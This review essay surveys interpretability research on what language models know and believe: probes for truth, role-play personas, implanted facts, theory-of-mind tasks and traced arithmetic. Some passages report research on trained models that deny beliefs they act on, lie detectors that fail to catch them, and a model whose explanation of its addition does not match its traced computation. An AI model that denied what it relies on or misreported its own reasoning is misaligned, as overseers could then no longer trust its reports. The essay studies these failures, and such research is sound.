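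Some reported gaps come from comparing different quantities. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2, whose training text is public, multiple-choice questions about things that appear in that text exactly once. The 7B model answered 54% correctly, while a linear probe for whether an answer was correct scored 84%. They take this 30-point gap as evidence that the model encodes rare facts it fails to express. But a probe can detect that the model is unsure, and so probably wrong, even if the model doesn't encode the right answer. The gap is 31 points (64% against 33%) for news events from after the model's training, which it cannot have learned about. Ye and colleagues accept that the two scores are not directly comparable and rely on how conditions rank under each measure. They report that, by this standard, the gap appears only for material in the training text, but their figures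 for the 7B model contradict this. Questions about web pages in the training text rank 18 places higher by probe score than by accuracy, and questions about the later news events rank 17 places higher. Ranking several answers to the same question, as K does, avoids most of this problem.

A probe may also succeed by detecting how hard a question is for any model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on a different model's activations usually did about as well as probes on the model's own. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, which could hide an advantage of using a model's own activations. On the questions where the models differed, that advantage was about 5% for facts, and there was none for mathematics.

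Villuri and colleagues found that when the 4B model wrote out its own conclusions instead of judging given ones, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the model's activations did.

The output probabilities or a differently worded question are therefore enough to find or repair the constant YES, and probably enough for much of the causal result, without internal access. Activations have so far been needed for the higher K on facts, the partly computed walks, and the small advantage on questions where models disagree. A stronger score built from the output probabilities could still make them unnecessary for the facts.

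## Whether an assertion shows what the model believes

A model told to play Aristotle may assert that the Sun orbits the Earth, though it gives the modern answer in an ordinary chat. A model may also repeat a false claim from a document in the prompt, or change its answers to ones the user would prefer. The hidden-knowledge scores for facts do not establish whether a model believes the answer it gives.

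People can also say things they do not believe. In a standard philosophical paradox, the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. Reading the same sentence aloud from a worksheet is fine. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on such sentences. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted them 53 percentage points more often when a character read them aloud than when she asserted them. The models' reasoning suggests that they recalled a rule about the paradox instead of working out what the character believed. The test also concerns someone else's words. A model's own output could be closer to an assertion or to reading aloud, and we cannot tell which from the text alone.

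### Looking for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to find what a model takes to be true without using its answers or any labeled data. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

1. Turn each yes/no question into two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No".
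2. Save the model's activations at the end of each text.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", to remove the effect of the answer word itself.
4. Train a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimizing the average of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term penalizes a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. For the question "Are cats mammals?", probabilities of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. But 0.2 and 0.9, which would mean that cats are not mammals, also give 0.05. The loss is the same whichever end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result.

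Across five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' output probabilities with a balanced cutoff. A more relevant test for belief used prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions. The output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompts had little effect on the output accuracy of most of the other models, so the evidence that a probe stays accurate when the outputs become less accurate comes from a single model.

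### What else the probe might detect

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations. The probes reached a very low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. The lowest possible accuracy is 50%, because researchers keep whichever labeling scores better. At the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average of 0.968 and negated sentences an average of 0.035. The two averages add up to almost exactly 1, as the loss requires. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", even though subtracting each group's average activation was supposed to prevent this.

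A better way of removing the negation might fix that failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a deeper problem would remain, because many properties besides truth are consistent in the same way. The probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to 1, so consistency cannot separate "true" from "true and commonly believed". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method depends on a hidden assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference left in the activations once the effect of the answer word is gone.

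Training a probe on sentences labeled true or false does not remove the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also rebuilt a probe of this kind by Azaria and Mitchell. At the last layer it classified 82.6% of scientific facts correctly, but only 40.8% of their negations. Training it on the original facts and on negated sentences about companies raised its accuracy on the negated scientific facts to only 52.6%. Researchers can label only fairly uncontroversial sentences, and for these, being true nearly always coincides with being commonly believed and being easy to verify online.

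### Four standards for belief, applied to one probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, addressed the failure on negations. They gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, and included negated and opposite versions in the training data. Their simplest probe uses the difference between two averages,

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the mean activation for true statements and μ⁻ the mean for false ones. They call θ a truth direction. To test whether the model uses it, they added θ to the activations of false statements and asked the model to label them TRUE or FALSE. If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect is

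E = (D after the edit − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

An effect of 0 means the edit did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The paper also subtracts θ from true statements and calculates the reverse effect.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for judging whether such a direction counts as a belief, each of which a representation can meet to some degree. The table applies them to a truth direction that Marks and Tegmark obtained from number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") in the 13-billion-parameter model and tested on Spanish translations.

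| Standard | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct verdicts on statements the model should know | Over 95% on the translations |
| Coherence | Opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, equal ones on paraphrases | Mixed: "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, taken separately, have opposite truth directions |
| Uniformity | The same encoding for every subject | Transfers from numbers to Spanish, but city statements and their negations have nearly perpendicular directions at some layers |
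| Use | The model relies on it to produce outputs | Effect of 0.26 from false to true and 0.53 from true to false |

Each standard has a reason. True beliefs should help explain why a model performs well, and if rewording a sentence changes the belief a probe finds, it is unclear what the belief is about. Uniformity matters mainly for a practical reason, since it would let researchers read beliefs on subjects where nobody knows the answer. Use matters because it is how a belief guides action.

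By these standards, the number-comparison probe is accurate but only a partial success. Its weak effect does not show that the model lacks a usable truth direction, because the direction from city statements and their negations had effects of 0.85 and 0.97 on the same translations. But a direction that Marks and Tegmark trained to separate likely from unlikely text, with no facts involved, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, still more than the number-comparison direction's. Among the Spanish statements, true ones are nearly always more probable, so an edit can succeed there without changing anything specific to truth. Probability alone cannot explain the whole result, because probes for likely text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability diverge. For example, the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false.

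The test of use is also narrow, because the model only has to label a statement, whereas a belief should influence many kinds of output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood and seeing whether the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain. Marks and Tegmark did not run such tests, and they acknowledge that their statements cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe.

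A truth direction may also exist for reasons that have little to do with what the model itself believes. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed that one can arise in a small artificial transformer because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so tracking whether a text has been accurate so far helps to predict what comes next. A model could track accuracy this way for an author it is imitating, so role-play is a natural test.

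### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran such a test in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, published in June. They used 15 personas, ten of them historical figures and five typical members of an era. For each persona they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Charles Darwin, and 120 false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. They induced the personas in four ways:

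- a system prompt that describes the character;
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt;
- fine-tuning on 300 answers in character;
- Open Character Training, a longer process that trains the model on a written description of the character's voice and worldview.

For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment. This occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad material, in this case harmful medical advice, leads to harmful views on many subjects.

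The researchers scored the statements with a truth probe, on a scale where 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also placed a false claim in the model's previous turn and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Finally, they asked questions whose answers depend on the claim. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Rise in truth score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
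|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a persona | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned models answered 98.4% of questions about their identity in character. Yet they usually dropped the persona's false beliefs when challenged, often while still speaking as the character. When challenged on statements that both the persona and modern science accept, they defended them 64.9% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting and simple fine-tuning change what a model outputs but hardly change what it represents as true.

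The small rise supports the second half of that conclusion better than the scores do. The persona's false beliefs scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, so they must have scored about 0.38 before. That is below the midpoint, but much higher than ordinary falsehoods score. Many of these statements sound plausible, and the probe may be responding partly to plausibility. The comparison with emergent misalignment is also uneven, because the 0.28 score comes from statements that deny or praise historical atrocities, while the 56% figure covers 13 categories of statement.

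The challenge and the follow-up questions use only prompts and text, and they were enough to expose the shallow personas. Asking only "Does the aether exist?" would not have exposed them. The probe showed a difference between models that behaved similarly. Models with character training defended their claims about as often as the misaligned ones but showed a smaller rise in truth score. For individual statements, the truth score correlated only weakly with whether the model defended the statement, at 0.21 on average.

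### Facts implanted by prompts and documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how deeply a model holds a false fact. They tested whether the model applies the fact to related tasks, keeps to it under pressure, and has activations that resemble those for true statements. One of their 24 false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They either described the fact in a persuasive system prompt or fine-tuned the model on 40,000 artificial documents that treated it as true.

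Prompting and fine-tuning both worked at first. Models used the wrong temperature when they wrote code for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. When a second model argued against a false claim over four turns, the prompted models often gave it up, while the fine-tuned ones mostly defended it unless it was absurd.

A standard truth probe did not show this difference. It usually classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false after either method, except for the most absurd claims. This seems to conflict with the finding that persona prompts barely change truth scores. The conflict may come from the prompts, since one kind presents a claim as fact and the other presents a character who believes it, but the studies also used different probes and layers. Giving up a claim under pressure is also weak evidence that a model never believed it, because a model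 that learned something only from its prompt may have good reason to drop it when the next message argues against it.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, some of which were also implanted. It caught most of the falsehoods, missing only the most plausible of those implanted by fine-tuning, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. But this probe relied partly on how surprising or hypothetical a statement seemed, so detecting a falsehood does not prove that the model disbelieved it.

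Some models behaved as if they believed a claim in one situation but not in another. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, a model used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

### Belief as a pattern in behavior

Many philosophers would say that a belief needs no internal "true" label. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and reason in certain ways. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has a belief if attributing it explains the system's behavior well and makes that behavior rational (*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, 2024). *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a simulated character, run by a language model, that was given the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Without that goal and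 the related beliefs, little would unify the character's many conversations that day. On either view, asking about the same thing in many ways provides the right kind of evidence.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case, 16 prompts asked for probabilities or decisions. Some of the decisions were equivalent. Acting if the probability exceeds one third, taking a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1, and treating a missed case as twice as costly as a false alarm should all lead to the same choice. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number z between 0 and 1 for each case, interpreted as the model's degree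 of belief. For decision j,

log-odds of acting = αⱼ + βⱼ · log-odds(z), with βⱼ > 0,

so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely.

They estimated z from some of the answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were less consistent and often required a higher probability when the decision was a bet. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

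The result suggests that direct questions are a surprisingly good way to find out what a model believes, at least when the model has no reason to misreport. It also makes it harder to say what holds the belief. When the researchers had a model reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in its later probability estimates depended on which reasoning text it was continuing. Smolin and Wilder do not claim to settle whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state.

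Herrmann and Levinstein's reply to the behavioral view is mostly practical. Economists can infer people's beliefs from bets, but a model cannot collect its winnings and may have no stable preferences. Its behavior is also limited to text, while researchers can inspect and edit its activations freely. The 2026 results weaken this reply, because the capable models' decisions fitted a single degree of belief even though the models were not paid. Their related objection from 2023 is harder to answer. They note that a model can respond to everything in its prompt, so no wording can take it out of context to reveal what it really thinks. If a model played Darwin consistently enough, its decisions would also fit a single degree of belief in the aether. An interpretationist could accept that the character believes in the aether, but a researcher who wants to know what the model would rely on outside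 the role needs evidence from other contexts.

### A model that denies what it uses

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to behave in ways that contradict what they assert. One learned to treat the user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. When asked directly, it answered that it had no information about the user's gender. The translation is ordinary behavioral evidence that contradicts this assertion. On unfamiliar tasks, the versions built on Qwen 3.6 27B showed their learned gender assumption 78% of the time.

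The researchers then tested lie detectors on 13 such models, measuring balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rates for lies and for honest answers. Two activation probes and a classifier of output probabilities had scored 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary models prompted to lie. On the trained models, the probes scored 0.52 and 0.65, and the classifier scored 0.50, which is chance. Another language model that read both the reasoning and the answers scored 0.82, but this method had an advantage because the researchers had kept only answers whose reasoning showed the hidden belief.

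A false statement is a lie only if it contradicts what the model believes. A model that has learned to repeat a falsehood may have come to believe it, or may only be producing a trained response. Researchers therefore have to establish what the model believes before they can test a lie detector, and establishing that is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Their tests can include only lies that some method already exposes, so the dataset would have excluded a model that also hid its belief in its translations and reasoning.

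## Stories about characters with mistaken beliefs

A language model often has to keep track of what somebody else believes, whatever it believes itself. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states theory of mind. Since 1983 they have tested children for it with false-belief tasks, which are stories about a character who is wrong about something. Language models began passing these tasks around 2023, and researchers soon started arguing about what that shows.

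### One cat, two containers

John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes home. Where will he look for the cat?

John last saw the cat in the basket, but it has since moved to the box, so the right answer to "Where does John think the cat is?" is "basket". Answering "box", as children under about four often do, gives the cat's real location and ignores what John saw. Researchers also ask where the cat really is, because a model that missed the move could answer "basket" without taking John's belief into account.

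Answering "basket" does not prove that a model tracks John's belief. A program that always names the first container in the story would give the same answer, and so would one that names whichever container the cat is not in. Changing the story can expose these shortcuts. If both containers are transparent, John can see the cat when he walks in, so the right answer becomes "box", but both programs still answer "basket".

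### Kosinski's claim and Ullman's alterations

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several models 40 false-belief tasks. The first version of GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40% of them, about the same as children of three and a half. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, about the same as six-year-olds, and GPT-3.5 did better. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language. Anyone who disagreed would have to explain why the same tests count as evidence of theory of mind in children.

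In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to two of the stories and measured GPT-3.5's token probabilities. One was the cat story, in which the model had given "basket" a probability of 98%. In the other, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She cannot see inside and reads the label, so she should expect chocolate. Ullman tested the character's belief in each altered story with two prompts, one direct and one indirect. For the indirect prompt, the model had to complete "She loves eating" or "John will look for the cat in the". The table shows the probability of the answer that was right in the original story but is wrong in the altered one.

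| Change to the story | Direct prompt | Indirect prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
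| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

Some of these tests are flawed. If Sam cannot read, she has no reason to expect popcorn either. The cat stories also keep a sentence saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which is hard to reconcile with Mark's phone call. Even so, the model failed the direct prompt in all eight cases, which is hard to attribute to wording. The exact probabilities are less reliable. With the transparent bag, an accidental double space changed the most likely completion of "She loves eating" from popcorn to chocolate.

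Kosinski then made the test much stricter. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (PNAS, 2024) adds three versions of every false-belief story in which the character is not mistaken, and repeats all four with the two contents swapped. A model has to answer 16 prompts correctly to solve one task. GPT-3.5 now solved only 20% of the tasks, but GPT-4 solved 75%, again performing like six-year-olds.

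In one of the new versions, which resembles Ullman's story about the friend, a cousin calls after Sam has read the label and says to ignore it. GPT-4 completed this story with "popcorn" 99.6% of the time. In Ullman's story, however, the label came last, and Ullman had found that a late label strongly affected GPT-3.5's answers. In a version where Sam looks into the bag before reading the label, GPT-4 answered "popcorn" 88.5% of the time.

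De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested more recent models in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They wrote a new story for each of Ullman's principles, because the published ones might have been in the training data. They found that models trained to reason before answering, including GPT-5 and Claude, coped consistently better with altered tasks and prompts. They attribute this to the models finding the right solution more reliably, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds.

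*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review from October, still describes frontier models' performance on these tests as brittle. The most dramatic figures come from a program that varies who enters, leaves, talks and moves things, then searches for stories that models get wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on these stories, but this is weak evidence about its accuracy on typical ones. GPT-4o is also older than the reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested.

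### What the answers leave open

Ullman argues that a few failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine gets 100 products like 3 × 7 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody would average the results and conclude that it has learned to multiply. Citing Block, Ullman adds that even a model that passed every variation might lack theory of mind, depending on how it produced its answers. Passing Kosinski's controls rules out the simplest shortcuts, but other explanations remain, such as learned associations (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*).

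A model that fails on an altered story may have failed at something other than tracking beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, made small changes to a story in which Sam sees a transparent bag wrongly labelled "chocolate", to find out where models fail. The models often missed an inference that people make automatically, that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. A model that misses this inference might answer "chocolate" because it has an internal state for Sam's belief but fills it with the wrong snack. A model with no such state might give the same answer by merely repeating the label.

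GPT-3.5's error on the story in which Mark moves the cat himself is harder to explain this way, because that story requires no inference about what anyone can see. The error is good evidence that, at least in this case, the model was following the pattern of a familiar story.

### Two points of view in one model

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for characters' beliefs in the activations of Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement about the milk and trained probes to predict whether Noor would believe it and whether an all-knowing reader would.

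| Statement | Noor sees the swap | Noor does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| "The pitcher contains almond milk" | True for both | True for the reader only |
| "The pitcher contains oat milk" | False for both | True for Noor only |

The researchers trained a separate probe for each attention head, one of the many units that work in parallel within an attention step. Probes on many heads could identify the reader's view. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

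Whether Noor believes a statement depends on the combination of which milk it names and whether she saw the swap. As with black and white discs in Othello, a linear probe cannot compute this combination by itself, so the model must already have computed it.

To test whether the models use this information, Zhu and colleagues steered the heads along a direction that represents "true for the character, false for the reader". The table gives accuracy on questions about what the character believes. "Both" is the share of stories for which the model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly.

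| Model | Steering | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | True for the character | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | True for the character, false for the reader | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B | True for the character, false for the reader | 63% | 74% | 38% |

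Without steering, Mistral got two thirds of the false-belief questions wrong, although probes on some of its heads could recover the character's view. Steering helped it tell the two versions of each story apart. The result for DeepSeek is much weaker than its rise from 47% to 74% suggests. The two versions have opposite answers, so a model that gets exactly one of them right has usually given the same answer to both. Judging by the scores, this happened in 46% of stories before steering and 61% after. Steering seems mainly to have made DeepSeek favor the outdated answer, whatever the character had seen.

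The direction also modestly improved results on other tasks. When Mistral had to predict what the character would do, the share of stories for which it got both versions right rose from 26% to 33%. When it had to infer the character's belief from an action, the share rose from 16% to 22%.

### How a model looks up a belief

These experiments do not show how a model arrives at its answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps Llama-3-70B-Instruct takes to reach one. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The prompt asks what one of them believes a container holds, and tells the model to answer "unknown" if the character has no way to know.

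Prakash and colleagues call the basic operation a lookback. It works a bit like a cloakroom ticket. The model attaches one copy of a label to some information in the story and puts a matching copy at a later token. When it needs the information, attention matches the two copies and fetches it. The labels encode order, such as "first character" or "second drink". There are three lookbacks:

1. The model stores the labels of the character and the container at the word for the drink. A question about Carla and the cup then retrieves the label "second drink".
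2. That label retrieves the drink itself, "coffee".
3. If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, another lookback makes information about Carla available for questions about Bob.

The best evidence comes from patching the last token of the prompt. Suppose the model is about to answer "coffee", the second drink in its story. The researchers replace the token's activations with those from another story, where the answer is "tea", the first drink. When they patch after layer 56 (of 80), the output becomes "tea" in all 80 test cases, so by then the activations contain the drink itself. When they patch between layers 34 and 52, the output becomes "beer", the first drink in the original story. Neither story would produce that answer without the patch, but it would be expected if the patch carried only the label "first drink".

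They also patched the sentence that says whether one character can see the other. Replacing that sentence's activations in layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink that the character would have seen.

The interventions gave matching results in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, but the stories cover a narrow range of situations. The 80 cases include only questions the model had answered correctly. No character in the main dataset holds a false belief, because no one changes a drink after it has been poured. Each character either knows what a container holds or doesn't. To study false beliefs, Prakash and colleagues used BigToM, the collection that includes the story about Noor. They found what they call preliminary signs of the same steps there, but the information lay in different directions of the activations. When a story had three characters, none of the three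 models could reliably answer questions that depended on who could see whom.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Two studies from 2026 also find that much of the computation happens when the model processes the question. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used texts like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They designed the texts so that a model could not succeed by copying the last color or the only color. Three models with 3 billion parameters failed or depended on the order of the clauses, while three with 7 billion succeeded in either order. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on a task of this kind.

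Steele and colleagues found a small set of directions that holds the color in the same way for beliefs and for facts. Another set of directions at the end of the question, which they call a router, separates the two. When they copied the router's part of the activations from a text about someone's belief that a different object had a different color, the model's answer changed from the cup's real color to the color Anna believed it to be, not to the color from the other text. This happened in every case and in all three model families. When they removed the router for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to 0%.

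Using a probe alone could have been misleading. In one model, a probe at the color word distinguished believed colors from real ones with perfect accuracy. But swapping the directions that control the answer at that word affected questions about belief and questions about reality almost equally, so the information could be decoded there but did not select the answer.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, asked whether language models track false beliefs using mechanisms specific to minds. They compared false beliefs with outdated photographs of a food truck on a street it has since left, and with Python code in which a later change to `a` leaves `b` unchanged after `b = a.copy()` but also changes `b` after `b = a`.

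In Qwen2.5-14B, the same group of attention heads responded to whether a belief, photograph or variable still matched the current state of things, and later heads retrieved the old or the new value. Adding the direction for an outdated photograph to the first group shifted answers about beliefs by 23.2 logits, slightly more than the direction from the belief stories (20.9). The direction from the code shifted them by 15.6. Transfer the other way was weaker. Belief directions produced 68% of the photograph effect and 36% of the code effect.

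Sahin and colleagues did not find a mechanism used only for beliefs, though they don't rule one out. On this evidence, the model does more than repeat a memorized story. It represents whether John's information is out of date, but it may represent whether a photograph of the cat is out of date in much the same way.

The internal studies broadly agree, but it is not yet known whether the router, the lookback labels and these heads are parts of one mechanism. The studies also only partly answer Ullman's question, because they mostly examine simple stories about which the models answer questions correctly. Sahin and colleagues have not yet tested whether the same heads control the answers in the more varied stories on which models fail.

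## How a model adds two numbers and how it says it does

Researchers can ask a model how it reached an answer. They can check the model's self-report only where they have traced the process that produced the answer, as they have for the addition of two-digit numbers.

### Tracing 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward steps using 30 million features. Each feature is a unit that responds to a fairly specific pattern, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph of how the active features influence one another and the output.

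On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates another for sums near 92. The other path determines the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 acts like an entry in a lookup table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

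The team also suppressed some of these features in Haiku itself. Without the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit changed to 8, as it would be for 9 + 9. The pattern didn't hold exactly for the final 9, where suppression gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

The same lookup feature is active in text that contains no sums. In one academic citation, Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

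### A correct method and a wrong report

The researchers also asked Haiku for the sum in a conversation. It answered 95, and when they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens to get 9. They traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so asking in ordinary English had not made it switch to the school method.

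The explanation gives a correct method for getting 95, but it is accurate as a report of the model's computation only if the model got the 9 in 95 from 3 + 5 + 1. In the traced computation, the 9 comes from an estimate of the whole sum, with no separate carry. The first step of the explanation is closer to the truth, because the model has something like a stored result for 6 + 9.

Checking the arithmetic cannot expose the error, and a wrong answer might not expose it either. If Haiku had answered 85, it could have missed a carry or estimated the sum as 88 instead of 92.

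Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training shaped its addition circuit directly, without any description of the circuit. A person who knew only the two numbers and the school method could have written Haiku's explanation. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people use general theories to explain their choices.

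Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, class explanations like this one as incomplete rather than false, because they leave out a shortcut. That seems too generous, since the model's explanation included a carry that the tracing did not find. But the tracing could have missed a carry, because its graphs describe the imitation network rather than the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues also estimate that they get satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then capture only a small part of the mechanism.

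### Many rules or a set of clocks

A model can also get sums right by other methods. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in four open models, including GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, and found many simple rules, which they call a bag of heuristics. When Llama3-8B computes 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each one adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the most likely answer.

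About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for Llama3-8B to do arithmetic well. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the most important neurons to a recognizable rule. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems where that rule applies by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. On problems the model got wrong, the applicable neurons' combined push toward the correct answer was slightly weaker than on problems it got right, even though more neurons applied on average.

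Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B encode a number a approximately as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where C is a matrix fitted to the activations. There are nine terms in the brackets, one for the number itself and two for each value of T. Each pair works like the hand of a clock with T marks. On the ten-mark clock, 36 points to 6 and 59 points to 9. Turning the hand by 6 marks and then by 9 more takes it once around and on to 5, the last digit of the sum. On the hundred-mark clock, the same procedure gives 95.

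To test whether the models use this encoding, the researchers ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number and replaced the activations at that number with the fitted helix for a, the first number in the original problem. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original problem's answer by 7.21. Copying in the actual activations for a raised it by 8.34, and using a polynomial fit raised it by only 3.09. In GPT-J, attention moves the helices for the two numbers to the last token, feed-forward steps in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer.

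The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the mechanism, and it can't be explained by a difference between models because both papers study GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. For example, a neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 is a heuristic in one paper's terms and a reading of the ten-mark clock in the other's. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with periodic functions fitted to them, which preserved about 75% of the performance with the real inputs. Haiku's last-digit path also looks like a ten-mark clock, and its size path looks like a rule for a range of results.

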